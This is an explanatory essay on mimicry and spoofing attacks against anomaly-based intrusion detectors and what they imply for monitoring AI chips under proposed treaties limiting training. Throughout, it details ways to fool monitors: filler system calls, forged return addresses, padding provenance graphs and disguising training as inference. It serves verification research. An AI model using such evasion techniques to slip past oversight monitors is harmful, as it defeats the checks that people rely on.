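# Mimicry attacks on anomaly detectors and what they imply for monitoring AI computing

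## What do anomaly detectors and compute monitors do?

An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Security engineers use these detectors to notice intruders on computers and sabotage in industrial plants. A compute monitor, which is a newer idea, checks what AI chips are doing, especially whether someone is training a new model on them. Both are vulnerable to mimicry attacks, in which someone who knows what the monitor accepts rearranges a harmful activity until it looks acceptable. Security researchers have studied these attacks on ordinary computers since 2002, and the first systematic trials on AI chips date from 2026.

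A bank can look for card theft in two ways. In signature detection, also called misuse detection, it keeps a list of thieves' usual tricks, such as a tiny test purchase followed at once by a large one, and blocks any card whose use matches an entry. In anomaly detection, it learns each customer's habits and flags purchases that don't fit them. Signature detection misses any trick that isn't on the list. Anomaly detection can catch new tricks, but it also flags purchases by customers on holiday, and it misses a thief who has read the owner's statements and shops where the owner shops. Wagner and Soto (2002) studied only anomaly detectors in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* because they thought signature detection was too easy to evade.

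### A program's habits

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. System calls are worth watching because a program can do calculations in its own memory without them, but normally needs them to affect the rest of the machine. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built a detector that monitored these calls. They watched only privileged programs, which can access more of the machine than an ordinary user's programs can and behave more consistently than people do.

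The detector first learns from a record of normal running. It slides a short window along the record and stores in a database which calls come one place after each call, two places after it and so on. Forrest and colleagues gave an example that looks ahead three places and treats this run of eight calls as normal: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap places a file in memory; getrlimit asks about a resource limit.) Since "open" is followed once by "read" and once by "getrlimit", the database allows either call immediately after it. The detector then slides the same window along a new run and counts the pairs of calls that the database lacks at that spacing. If the fourth call changes from "mmap" to "open", four pairs fail to match. A run of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

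Their main subject was sendmail, a Unix mail program. They composed 112 test messages to exercise as much of its normal behaviour as they could, including long messages, forwarded mail and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the database held only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that the database covered about 0.00005% of all possible patterns. The method works because this share is so small, since a program that normally produced every possible pattern could never produce an anomalous one.

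The attacks stood out, though not by much. With a window of eleven, mismatch rates in the successful intrusions ranged from 0.3%, for an attack through an old mail alias, to 5.3%, for one run of an attack that overwrote part of the running program. A forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts keep passing a message back and forth, is a fault rather than an attack, and it scored 2.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the weakest intrusion would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues reported the rates without setting a threshold, so their experiment did more to establish a usable signal than to produce a finished alarm.

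They also acknowledged that the detector recorded a program opening a file but not which file it opened, and that it ignored timing. They warned that it would miss an intrusion that produced only ordinary sequences of calls, and probably an intruder using someone else's password. Six years later, Wagner and Soto demonstrated the first kind of intrusion by rewriting a known attack so that a later detector based on this one let it pass.

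Later researchers mostly used a variant that stores whole sequences of calls, and often overlooked that the 1996 version stored pairs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, showed that the difference matters because pairs can recombine into sequences that the program never produced (Somayaji had worked on the original). On records from a name server, with a window of six, the pair method accepted about 9.4 million sequences and the whole-sequence method 958. The pair method also raised about one false alarm every four days, compared with nine a day for the whole-sequence method. An administrator would much prefer the pair method for its fewer false alarms, but the larger set of accepted sequences also gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

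### Training, inference and the reason to tell them apart

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, while inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Inference uses only forward passes, in which the chips run data through the weights to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser step, which makes the change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the computation of running the model over it. A monitor also needs a rule for borderline stretches of measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second stretch as training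 if it contains at least one complete optimiser step.

Several proposed agreements would restrict training but leave inference largely alone. The most fully drafted is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The aim is to stop anyone from creating more capable systems while letting hospitals, firms and ordinary users keep the ones they have. Banning the chips themselves would be simpler to verify, but it would end those uses and remove a country's main incentive to join. Scher and colleagues also thought it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an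 existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

That last argument rests on their judgement that running the models of August 2025 could not bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that the controls would also have to cover inference if a model could do a good deal of AI research by itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, already proposes that an international agency oversee the running of AI systems as well as their training.

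When the line is drawn between training and inference, someone has to find out which of the two a chip is doing, and the hardware reveals little because the same chips do both. A register can show where chips are but, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, not what they are doing. There is also little time to find out. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data center with a thousand times as many would get there in under a day. Monitoring therefore requires workload classification, which means deciding from measurements whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Under the draft agreement, chips must be switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use, so how much legitimate work can continue depends on how good the classification is.

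*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would put inspectors on site, and four would check activity both with mechanisms on the chip and with measurements outside it. The paper treats secret data centres as a separate problem that gets harder as the amount of computing worth hiding shrinks. Disguise is a problem at known data centres, where inspectors can see the building but have to judge whether it is doing what it appears to be doing.

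No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require such monitoring. The United States required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until January 2025, when the government rescinded the executive order that imposed the requirement. Recent diplomacy has focused on other measures. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation at the November meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A ten-country declaration the same month addresses the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco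 Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Compute monitors are therefore research projects and draft treaty articles, and the evidence about them comes from laboratories.

Some compute monitors are not anomaly detectors in the 1996 sense. Rahman and Tajdari built theirs from labelled examples of training, inference and other work, including disguised training, so it can recognise known tricks as well as usual habits, as the bank does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares a similar classifier with a detector built without any examples of training, which is more like the sendmail monitor.

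### Changed behaviour and false readings

An evader is a party that tries to pass off prohibited computing as permitted. It can fool a monitor in two ways. One is mimicry, which means changing its behaviour so that true readings look like permitted behaviour. The other is spoofing, which means forging or replacing the readings without changing its behaviour. A thief with a stolen bank card could mimic the owner by shopping as the owner does, or spoof the bank's monitoring by breaking in and editing the transaction record.

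Spoofing is a worry when a monitor relies on telemetry, the measurements that a chip or data centre reports about its own activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator could make up readings, or replay old ones from authorised work while running something else. Its experiments therefore measure power draw with a current probe that belongs to the verifier. Power draw is a side channel, a physical trace of computation, as are timing and electromagnetic emissions.

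A trustworthy probe does not prevent mimicry, because it accurately measures a workload that somebody has disguised. The remedies for the two problems have little overlap, but the literature uses "spoofing" for both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call several measurements "easily spoofable" because an operator could slow its training down until it resembled inference, which is mimicry under the definitions above.

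### Three kinds of evader

How much an evader can do depends on what it controls. Rahman and Tajdari describe two cases. In one, a cloud customer rents time on a provider's chips and controls only its own software, while the provider controls the operating system, the hardware and the meter. The customer might split one training run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount of computing. Catching this depends on whether each provider can recognise its own share as training.

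A data-centre operator runs the machines, controls all their software and assigns their jobs. In this case an outside regulator does the monitoring, and it can rely on the chips' telemetry only if the operator cannot tamper with that data. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or around a chip that measures or limits the chip's use and resists tampering. Their results for an operator who tries to evade monitoring hold only if someone manages to build such a mechanism.

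Scher and Thiergart also consider a state that tries to defeat verification. It may control the buildings and the software, has physical access to the chips, and could spend billions of dollars on the effort. They warn against assuming that governments will behave like companies. A company may avoid a training method because it wastes money, but a government that badly wants the result may accept the expense. A state can also pressure the people involved, which is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

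### What a test result means

A monitor's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of prohibited activity it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of permitted activity it flags by mistake. Even a low false-positive rate can make a monitor unusable if it issues verdicts often. Suppose a monitor judges each chip every thirty seconds and wrongly flags 3% of the intervals of permitted work, close to the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured on undisguised work. A chip doing only permitted work would then set off about 86 alarms a day. A real system would pool many verdicts before making an accusation or require stronger evidence for each alarm, though requiring stronger evidence lets more prohibited training go undetected. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which needs to keep its customers.

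A detection rate also means little unless we know what the evader knew and what the monitor was trained on. In a white-box test, the evader knows the monitor's inner workings. Wagner and Soto considered this the natural assumption for any widely used detector, since its code will leak sooner or later. In a held-out test, the monitor faces a kind of disguise that was absent from its training. Rahman and Tajdari ran such tests by sorting their disguises into twenty families, training the classifier on all but one and testing it on the one left out. New recordings of a familiar disguise are much easier to detect, so a high detection rate on them is little evidence that the monitor would catch an adversary with new ideas. The two tests can be combined, and the combination is the relevant case when the evader is a state with a good intelligence service.

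### An intruder and a state

The older research concerns an intruder who takes over someone else's program. The intruder has to break in, work within what that program can do, and evade an owner who wants to detect intrusions. A state that hides training in its own data centre does not have to break in. It writes the software, and it can influence the permitted work from which the monitor learns to recognise normal activity. In these respects, the research on hijacked programs probably understates how well a state could evade detection.

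In other ways, the comparison with intruders overstates how easily a state could evade monitoring. Most of the intrusions that Forrest and colleagues studied were over very quickly, whereas the projects that concern Baker and colleagues occupy thousands of chips for months. A state would have to keep up its disguise throughout and still run the backward passes. Unlike an intruder, it is also bound by an agreement under which refusing to cooperate with inspectors can count as evidence of a violation.

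Normal behaviour also varies more in a public data centre than it did in sendmail. Sendmail was one program with fixed code, and 1,500 entries were enough to describe its normal behaviour. A data centre that serves the public constantly takes on new models and customers, so its monitor must either tolerate a lot of variety or raise alarms at legitimate changes.

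## How was the first system-call monitor fooled, and what did it cost?

In 2000, Somayaji and Forrest, who had both worked on the 1996 sendmail experiment, released pH (short for process homeostasis), which monitored every program running on a computer. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delay* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) reported that by delaying or aborting a suspicious program's system calls, pH could stop intrusions before they compromised the machine. Two years later, Wagner and Soto tried to get an intrusion past it. They chose pH largely because it was the only working detector of its kind whose code they could download. They had wanted to examine several others, so the lack of results for those detectors is not evidence that they were safer.

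The tested version compares each sequence of six system calls with a database of normal sequences. It counts the mismatches, m, among the last 128 calls and delays each new call by 2^m units of time. The delay is one unit with no mismatches, 1,024 with ten, and over a million with twenty. This barely slows a program that does something slightly odd but effectively stops an obvious attack.

Wagner and Soto installed pH on a fresh Linux machine, disconnected from the network, and trained it for two days on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads. They picked an existing attack script for that server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it. They then trained a new database from scratch, so that pH could not have learned any part of the attack as normal.

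### Two sets of traces

A trace is the ordered list of system calls that a program makes. Wagner and Soto defined A as the set of traces that the monitor accepts, and M as the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets overlap (A ∩ M ≠ ∅), because the attacker can then use a trace that achieves the goal without raising an alarm.

Suppose that letters stand for calls and that a monitor with a window of two has learned from this record:

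a b c e c a d

The monitor has stored the pairs ab, bc, ce, ec, ca and ad, and A contains every string built only from those pairs. An attacker needs to make call b and later call d. The attacker's calls differ in their details from the program's own b and d, but the monitor records only the letters. The string "b d" raises an alarm because that pair never occurred in training. But if calls c and a don't interfere with the attack, "b c a d" achieves the same result, and all three of its pairs are stored, so it belongs to both A and M. If the attacker also needed a call f, which is not in any stored pair, no padding would help, and A and M would not overlap.

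An empty overlap rules out only the variants of the attack that the analyst thought to include in M. An attacker may be able to achieve the same goal with a variant that M leaves out.

For a real program the sets are too large to check by eye, but a computer can search them. With a window of six, whether the next call is acceptable depends only on the five calls before it, so Wagner and Soto represented A as a finite automaton, a network with one state for each run of five calls and a link for each call that the database allows next. They represented M as a second automaton that tracks how many steps of the attack are complete. They then combined the two into a single network and searched it for a path from the moment of takeover to the finished attack that raises no alarm. In a typical case A had a few thousand states, M had about half a dozen, and the combined network had a few tens of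 thousands, which took less than a second to search.

The same method can handle a detector that tolerates a few mismatches before raising an alarm, provided the automaton also counts the mismatches so far. Such tolerance reduces false alarms but enlarges A, so it can only help the attacker, though Wagner and Soto did not need it.

### Why almost anything could serve as filler

M was enormous because the attacker could insert any number of harmless calls before, between and after the steps of the attack. Wagner and Soto went through Linux's system calls and found that nearly all of them could serve as filler, since a program can make them in a way that has no effect. They were surprised by how easy such calls were to find. pH recorded only which call a program had made, not its details or outcome, so it could not distinguish a call that had no effect from one that did.

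The trace they eventually found is about 135 calls long, but only eight of those calls carry out the attack, which leaves roughly sixteen filler calls for every useful one. The filler added almost no delay because an ordinary computer gets through such calls in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas filler on an AI chip takes up time that the chip could have spent training.

An attacker can also do harm without making any system calls. Wagner and Soto imagined a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. A system-call monitor can't detect that, though they thought an intruder could do only limited damage to the rest of the machine this way. That limit is less reassuring when the prohibited activity is AI training, which is mostly calculation. A monitor for training has to measure the calculation itself or some physical effect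 of it.

### The attack that pH ruled out

The first search found no overlap between A and M, even though Wagner and Soto had simplified the original fifteen-call script and allowed unlimited filler. After running the search a few more times, they found that it had failed because the script used three calls that no path through the database of normal behaviour reached. Any attack that included one of these calls would cause at least one mismatch.

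They therefore changed the attack by hand. One of the three calls was unnecessary. The other two opened an interactive session in which the intruder could have typed any commands. The revised attack instead made a single change, fixed in advance, that would let the intruder back in later with full privileges. The search found a trace for this version that caused no mismatches. The exploration took a few hours once the software existed.

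pH had therefore constrained the attacker without protecting the machine. Wagner and Soto regarded the new attack as similarly harmful, but they conceded that the example would have been more convincing if they had not had to modify the original. How much such a constraint is worth depends on how many outcomes would satisfy the attacker. An intruder who wants some foothold on a server has many to choose from. A state that wants a newly trained model can vary how it does the training, but it has to finish with a trained model.

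The trace caused no mismatches, so pH's delay would have stayed at one unit and no alarm threshold would have caught it. Wagner and Soto confirmed this with stide, a detector that stores whole sequences where pH stores pairs of calls. Stide is stricter, so pH must accept any trace that stide accepts. The attack therefore used only the much smaller set of sequences that the server had actually produced, and did not need the millions of extra ones that the pair method allows.

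They did not turn the trace into a working exploit or run it against a machine that pH was protecting. They had studied one script, one server program, one operating system in its default configuration and one detector, which in their view was enough to show that a risk existed but not how large it was. They also did not estimate how many security flaws would give an intruder enough control, and enough room for foreign code, to carry out the whole trace. The few hours of work were done by two specialists and do not include the time spent writing the search software. They did not study how much skill the attack would demand of anyone else, although by 2006 two other groups had automated the construction of such attacks.

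The test was hard on the attacker in one respect, because two days of large downloads exercise only part of what a file server can do. A server with more varied users would have given pH a larger database and so a larger A, which might have included some of the three calls the original script needed.

### Why six calls?

A few months before Wagner and Soto published, Tan and Maxion at Carnegie Mellon University had explained a related weakness. Designers of these detectors commonly used a window of six calls because shorter windows had missed one intrusion in earlier experiments on the sendmail data, but nobody knew why six worked. *Why 6?* traced the number to what Tan and Maxion called a minimal foreign sequence, a run of calls that never occurs in the training data although every shorter run inside it does.

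In the toy record, for example, the pairs bc and ca both occur, but the triple bca does not. A monitor with a window of two therefore finds no mismatch in bca, while a monitor with a window of three flags it.

Tan and Maxion tested the idea on artificial data. They generated a training stream of a million symbols from an alphabet of eight, with 98% of it repeating the same cycle. They planted single minimal foreign sequences, two to nine symbols long, in otherwise ordinary test streams and ran stide with every window length from two to fifteen. Stide detected a planted sequence if and only if its window was at least as long as the sequence. A second detector, which estimated how probable each symbol was given the ones before it, caught every sequence at every window length. Stide's misses were therefore evidently due not to the sliding window itself but to checking only whether a run had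 occurred before, and ignoring how rarely. The comparison favoured the second detector, though, because the researchers had assembled the planted sequences from rare pieces. An attacker who used common pieces would give that detector less evidence.

Tan and Maxion then went back to the recordings of attacks on sendmail. Ten of the eleven intrusion traces they tabulated contained a minimal foreign sequence only two calls long. The exception was a recording of the attack through an old mail alias, the kind that had stood out least in 1996. Its only minimal foreign sequence was six calls long, and the rule came from that trace alone. If the original researchers had joined it to their other recording of the same attack, a window of two would have been enough. Tan and Maxion could not establish that the attack had produced the six-call sequence, since a gap in the training data would have looked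 the same.

A defender cannot determine the right window length from records of normal behaviour because, by definition, those records contain no foreign sequences. An attacker who knows the length can try to make every foreign sequence in the attack longer than the window. Tan and Maxion reported preliminary signs that this would work. By October 2002, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion had a systematic method, which they described in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002). They first identified what a detector could not detect, then altered common attacks to exploit those gaps.

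Wagner and Soto, who had worked independently, called this work much more thorough than earlier treatments and noted that its results agreed with theirs although the methods differed. Inoue and Somayaji, in their 2007 comparison of the pair and whole-sequence methods, describe it as a full implementation of a mimicry attack on stide, so the evidence against the early monitors goes beyond a single trace that nobody ran.

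The natural remedy is a longer window. In the toy example, a window of three rejects "b c a d" because bca never occurred. But the attacker can switch to "b c e c a d", which needs two more pieces of filler but exactly copies a stretch of the training record, so no window of any length will reject it. Longer windows rule out recombinations that the program could never have produced, as Inoue and Somayaji noted in a 2007 paper, but they cannot exclude an attack that reproduces a full trace from the program's normal operation.

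Longer windows can also cause more false alarms. On the name-server records, Inoue and Somayaji measured nine false alarms a day for the whole-sequence method with a window of six, 34 with a window of ten, and more than 1,500, or over one a minute, with a window of 32. The pair method raised only about seven a day at 32. Tan and Maxion thought that an unnecessarily long window would use more computing power without affecting detection accuracy, which may be true of missed attacks but not of false alarms. By the time Wagner and Soto published, a new version of pH had moved to a window of nine. Wagner and Soto thought the change might improve security but had not tested it.

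### What the attacker had to know

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knew the detector's code, which they expected to leak, and had a good idea of its database. Each machine learns its own database, but they argued that an attacker could predict it. Most system software behaves much the same on any two machines that run the same version with the same configuration, so the attacker could collect databases from several similar machines and keep only the behaviour common to all of them.

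The predicted set, A′, does not have to be complete. If A′ contains only traces that are in A, then any trace in both A′ and M is also in A, and the attack will pass. Leaving out traces that the target accepts gives the attacker fewer options but adds no risk of detection, whereas including traces that the target never learned does add risk.

Wagner and Soto searched for attacks using the database of the machine under attack, a white-box test on the terms most generous to the attacker. They acknowledged that they had not measured how well an attacker could predict a target's database, or whether variety among machines would be a serious barrier. There is some reason to think variety could be. Inoue and Somayaji's 2007 comparison includes a month of records of a printing program from many machines. The pair method's advantage in false alarms was smaller for this program than for the others,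 and they attributed this to short training and the diversity of the machines. If usage varies that much, behaviour learned on one machine may well be foreign on another.

A defender can also create uncertainty deliberately. Inoue and Somayaji proposed a random mask, which makes the monitor compare only some positions in a long window, for example eight out of twenty. An attacker who doesn't know which positions count has to make all twenty look normal. Finding them by trial and error could take thousands of attempts, which administrators would probably notice. Masks also reduced the whole-sequence method's false alarms, from about 307 a day to an average of four with a window of twenty on the name server.

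There is less evidence that masks keep out intruders. Inoue and Somayaji compared masked and unmasked monitors on one ordinary attack and found similar numbers of mismatches, but they did not try a mimicry attack. An attacker who learned the mask would also have an easier task than against an unmasked monitor, because the ignored positions could hold any system call. Still, the mask is a small secret that the owner can replace, unlike the detector's published code.

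The attacker needs control as well as knowledge. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, pointed out that an attacker can insert filler at will only by running their own code inside the hijacked program. They judged that only one of the attacks in the 1996 experiments could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack. Most of the others exploited mistakes or risky features already in the program, which gave the attacker little choice over the calls it made. They argued that false alarms and the burden of training had done more than mimicry to keep anomaly detectors out of use, and that designers who concentrated on resisting mimicry had made their monitors worse in other ways. Somayaji had built pH and was defending his own line of work, but anyone can check the point about the 1996 attacks against the descriptions of them. This limit on intruders offers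 little reassurance about a state, which already has all the control an intruder must gain.

Filler calls, which do nothing, tend to have strange details. Inoue and Somayaji reported that a later monitor detected Wagner and Soto's attack by examining those details. The monitor's designers did not claim that it would detect every such attack, and they suggested using it alongside a monitor of call sequences.

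## Did monitors that saw more of a program hold up?

pH accepted Wagner and Soto's filler because it recorded which call a program made and nothing else about it. Over the next five years, researchers built monitors that also recorded where in the program each call came from and what it asked for, and added checks on whether anyone had tampered with the program's route from one call to the next. Each addition ruled out some attacks, usually at a modest cost in speed, and each left others possible.

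### Where a call came from

When one part of a program calls another, the computer records the address where it should resume afterwards. These return addresses are stored in a region of memory named the call stack, and together they show the chain of calls that led to the current point in the program. A monitor that reads them at every system call can distinguish opening a file during a login from opening one to write a log entry, even though the system call is "open" both times.

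If the two c's in the toy record a b c e c a d come from different places in the program, and so do the two a's, the record becomes a₁ b c₁ e c₂ a₂ d. A monitor with a window of two that ignores location accepts the attack "b c a d". One that records location rejects it, because only e followed c₁ in the record. But "b c e c a d" still passes if every call appears to come from the right place, since it copies part of the record exactly.

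Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect on four file-transfer and web servers, after training their monitor on millions of system calls. For each version of the monitor, they searched exhaustively for the shortest sequence of calls that would add a secret administrator account undetected. On one build of the Apache web server, the attack needed 28 calls to get past a monitor that checked return addresses but remembered only one previous call. When the monitor remembered two, no undetected version of the attack existed. The attack also had to include plausible addresses, which took up a few kilobytes for one program in some configurations, and the space available for foreign code is often small.

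Reading the addresses increased the time for a standard job, compiling the Linux kernel, from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or 5.9%. Gao and colleagues considered this increase small enough to recommend that such monitors always read the addresses. But they assumed that training had covered all of a program's normal behaviour, so they did not account for false alarms.

Gao and colleagues also found a way around the kind of monitoring they had recommended. Earlier designers had largely discounted the possibility that an intruder could forge return addresses, because the program itself uses them to determine which code to run next. Gao and colleagues forged them without detection in a small program written for the purpose. The attack evaded their own versions of two published monitors and a separate version by the researchers who had proposed call-stack monitoring. It was spoofing as well as mimicry,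 because the monitors read memory that the intruder already controlled.

Gao and colleagues suggested moving parts of the program to random addresses so that an intruder would not know which values to forge. They acknowledged that hostile code already running inside the program could search its memory for the new addresses, though the search would complicate the attack.

By then most researchers agreed that call-stack information made an intruder's task harder, but how much harder was less clear. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) built a tool that automated much of the intruder's work, and used it to exploit three vulnerable programs without alerting the leading monitors of the time. They also analysed three real applications to check that the method applied beyond their examples. With the tool, an intruder could make each call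 from a place that the monitor accepted, which left only the older problem of finding an acceptable sequence of calls. Three programs are too few to show how often this would succeed, but they do show that checking a call's origin doesn't guarantee that the program is under its owner's control.

### What a call asked for

An intruder who can use only a program's own calls, in their usual order and from their usual places, can still change their arguments, the details that a program supplies with each call, such as a file name or a user's number. An "open" call that normally names a mail folder might name the password file instead. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, therefore built a monitor that examined the arguments of calls and ignored their order.

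The monitor applies up to four tests to each argument of a call. It checks a string's length, its mix of characters, its structure (for example, slash, word, slash, word) and whether a value belongs to the small set that appeared in training. It then combines the results into a probability that the call is abnormal, and raises an alarm if that probability is above 50%.

Padding an attack with harmless calls doesn't help here, because the monitor judges each call separately. In its length test, if strings in training had mean length μ and variance σ², the monitor gives a longer string of length l the probability σ²/(l − μ)², an upper bound that holds for any distribution. If file names average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 5, a string of 120 characters scores 25/100², or 0.25%. Harmless calls before or after it don't change that score, and making the string longer lowers it.

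Mutz and colleagues tested the monitor on a well-known set of recordings from 1999. It caught all 25 attacks that it could in principle observe, with 39 false alarms among about 127,600 calls. On the same data, a sequence monitor of the 1996 type missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. Three other sequence-based methods missed between two and twelve attacks. The comparison somewhat favors the new monitor, because its designers chose what to measure after studying how known attacks showed up in call arguments.

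Mutz and colleagues then tested three more recent attacks, including the one Wagner and Soto had started from. The monitor flagged 86 of that attack's calls. They correctly pointed out that inserting filler would not have removed any of those alarms, but they had recorded the original attack, not the rewritten one. Of the 86 alarms, 84 came from attempts to start another program, and Wagner and Soto had changed the attack's ending as well as padding it. The rewritten version would trigger an alarm only if it still had to make at least one call with strange arguments.

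False alarms were rare on the research group's own mail server, where the monitor watched three programs for five days and raised 15, or about one for every 33,000 calls. A busy file server in another experiment made about 210 monitored calls a second. If false alarms rose in proportion, the monitor would raise roughly 550 a day there. Speed was less of a problem. Download times from that server were practically the same with and without the monitor, and processor load rose noticeably, from about 40% to 58%, only at around 3,000 calls a second.

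The monitor would miss an attack whose arguments looked like normal ones, and it could not detect someone reading secret files that an administrator had left open by mistake. Mutz and colleagues wanted to pair it with a sequence monitor so that an intruder would have to evade both.

### Guarding the route and adding noise

The attack that Kruegel and colleagues had automated depended on taking control of a program, giving it back and taking it again later. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007), in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, tried to prevent the attacker from regaining control. They used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, to find the stretches of code between the point where a sensitive argument gets its value and the point where a system call uses it. Inside those stretches, their system checks the stored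 addresses that direct the program to its next step. If an address has been altered, the system restores the correct one where it can and otherwise stops the program.

The checks took 3.1% of the running time of a small file-transfer server, 5.1% for a web server and 8.8% for sudo, a tool that runs single commands with administrator rights. These figures exclude time spent waiting for disks and networks. Bruschi and colleagues explained how the defence would block the attack on two example programs from the 2005 work, each about thirty lines long. Larger programs are harder to analyse correctly, and the researchers named errors in the analysis as a main source of both false alarms and missed attacks.

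They also left out attacks that alter only a program's data. If an intruder can change a file name in memory without diverting the program, every stored address remains correct and the program passes the check. An intruder has more chances to do this when there is more code between setting a value and using it.

In *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks* (2007), the same three researchers tried to make normal behaviour unpredictable. Their operating-system module follows a program's genuine system calls with extra ones that have no effect, in a pattern outsiders don't know. A sequence monitor then learns the noisy record as normal. The module adds no noise to calls from injected code, so an intruder who imitates the program's ordinary sequence no longer matches that record, and the intruder's calls stand out.

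Inoue and Somayaji's random mask, also from 2007, left the program's record unchanged and hid which parts of it the monitor compared. The noise scheme alters the record itself, which takes extra computing time. On an Apache web site, it added about 15 milliseconds to the original 252 milliseconds of system-call time, or roughly 6%. Its designers measured this slowdown but argued for the scheme's security without testing it against attacks. They conceded that an intruder could still use the method of Kruegel and colleagues, which makes calls from the program's genuine locations, so the module adds noise to them as usual.

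### Defeating a monitor and getting everything

Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson (2008), in *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors*, considered a monitor better than any of these. It has complete information about the arguments of every system call and how they relate to one another. It lacks only the content of the data that the program reads and writes. For example, it can detect that a mail server has received a message and written it to a certain file, but not what the message said.

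That one gap was enough to let an intruder stay inside the program unnoticed and harvest the information that passed through it. The attack was stealthier than earlier mimicry attacks, needed only skills that criminals already had, and did not have to be tailored to a particular monitor. Many of the monitors in use at the time had the same gap.

But the intruder could not obtain a root shell this way. A root shell is a command line with full administrator rights, which lets someone install software, read any file or erase the evidence. Parampalli and colleagues established this limit only for their own kind of attack, so a different attack on such a monitor might do better. They thought the weaker attack would still satisfy most criminals of the day, who wanted money and could sell information such as passwords without taking over the whole machine.

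In Wagner and Soto's terms, each goal has its own set M of traces that achieve it, and a monitor has a set A of traces that it accepts. A monitor that records more has a smaller A, which may exclude every trace that ends in a root shell but still include some that end in stolen data. Such a monitor fails a bank that needs to protect its customers' passwords, but it may be good enough for a power company concerned about someone taking over its controls.

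The same question arises for a compute monitor. An evader will probably always be able to run something on monitored chips without being noticed, such as a small experiment or a few minutes of training. The agreement fails only if activity the monitor accepts produces a model powerful enough to matter. Parampalli and colleagues' intruder settled for less than full control, and a state could similarly settle for a smaller model or a later one. A monitor that forced it to do so would have achieved part of the agreement's purpose.

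### Graphs of processes, files and connections

The monitors described so far watch one program at a time. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have turned to provenance graphs, which Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, compare to maps of how information flows through a computer. Each running program, file and network connection is a point, or node, and each interaction, such as a program reading a file, is a link between two nodes. If a browser downloads a file that then runs as a program and contacts an unfamiliar server, the graph shows the whole chain, even if the steps are days apart. Anomaly detectors can learn from these graphs as they did from system calls.

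Monitoring a history of activity seemed a promising answer to mimicry, because an intruder would have to disguise that history and not just a list of calls. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors that work this way, building two themselves because no usable version was available. All five recognised undisguised attacks well. The researchers then added harmless activity without changing the attacks themselves, and all of the more than one hundred attack samples got past every detector they were tested on.

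The detectors were weak largely because of how they summarised a graph. Most reduced the whole graph, or a sample of paths through it, to a few numbers and measured how far these were from the numbers for normal graphs. Suppose a graph has 100 pieces, of which ten are suspicious and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average score is 0.1. If the graph grows by 900 ordinary pieces, the average falls to 0.01, although the ten suspicious pieces are still there and look as odd as before. Real detectors use more elaborate summaries than an average, but the ones in the study had related weaknesses.

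The added activity ranged from 0.2% to 85% of the size of a normal graph. The highest figure was for a detector trained on recordings of a single person's browsing, and a more efficient disguise later reduced it to about 14%. Knowledge of how the detectors worked mattered much more than computing power. Preparing one of the larger disguises took less than two seconds, while a general-purpose machine-learning method for fooling graph classifiers had not succeeded once after seven days of computing.

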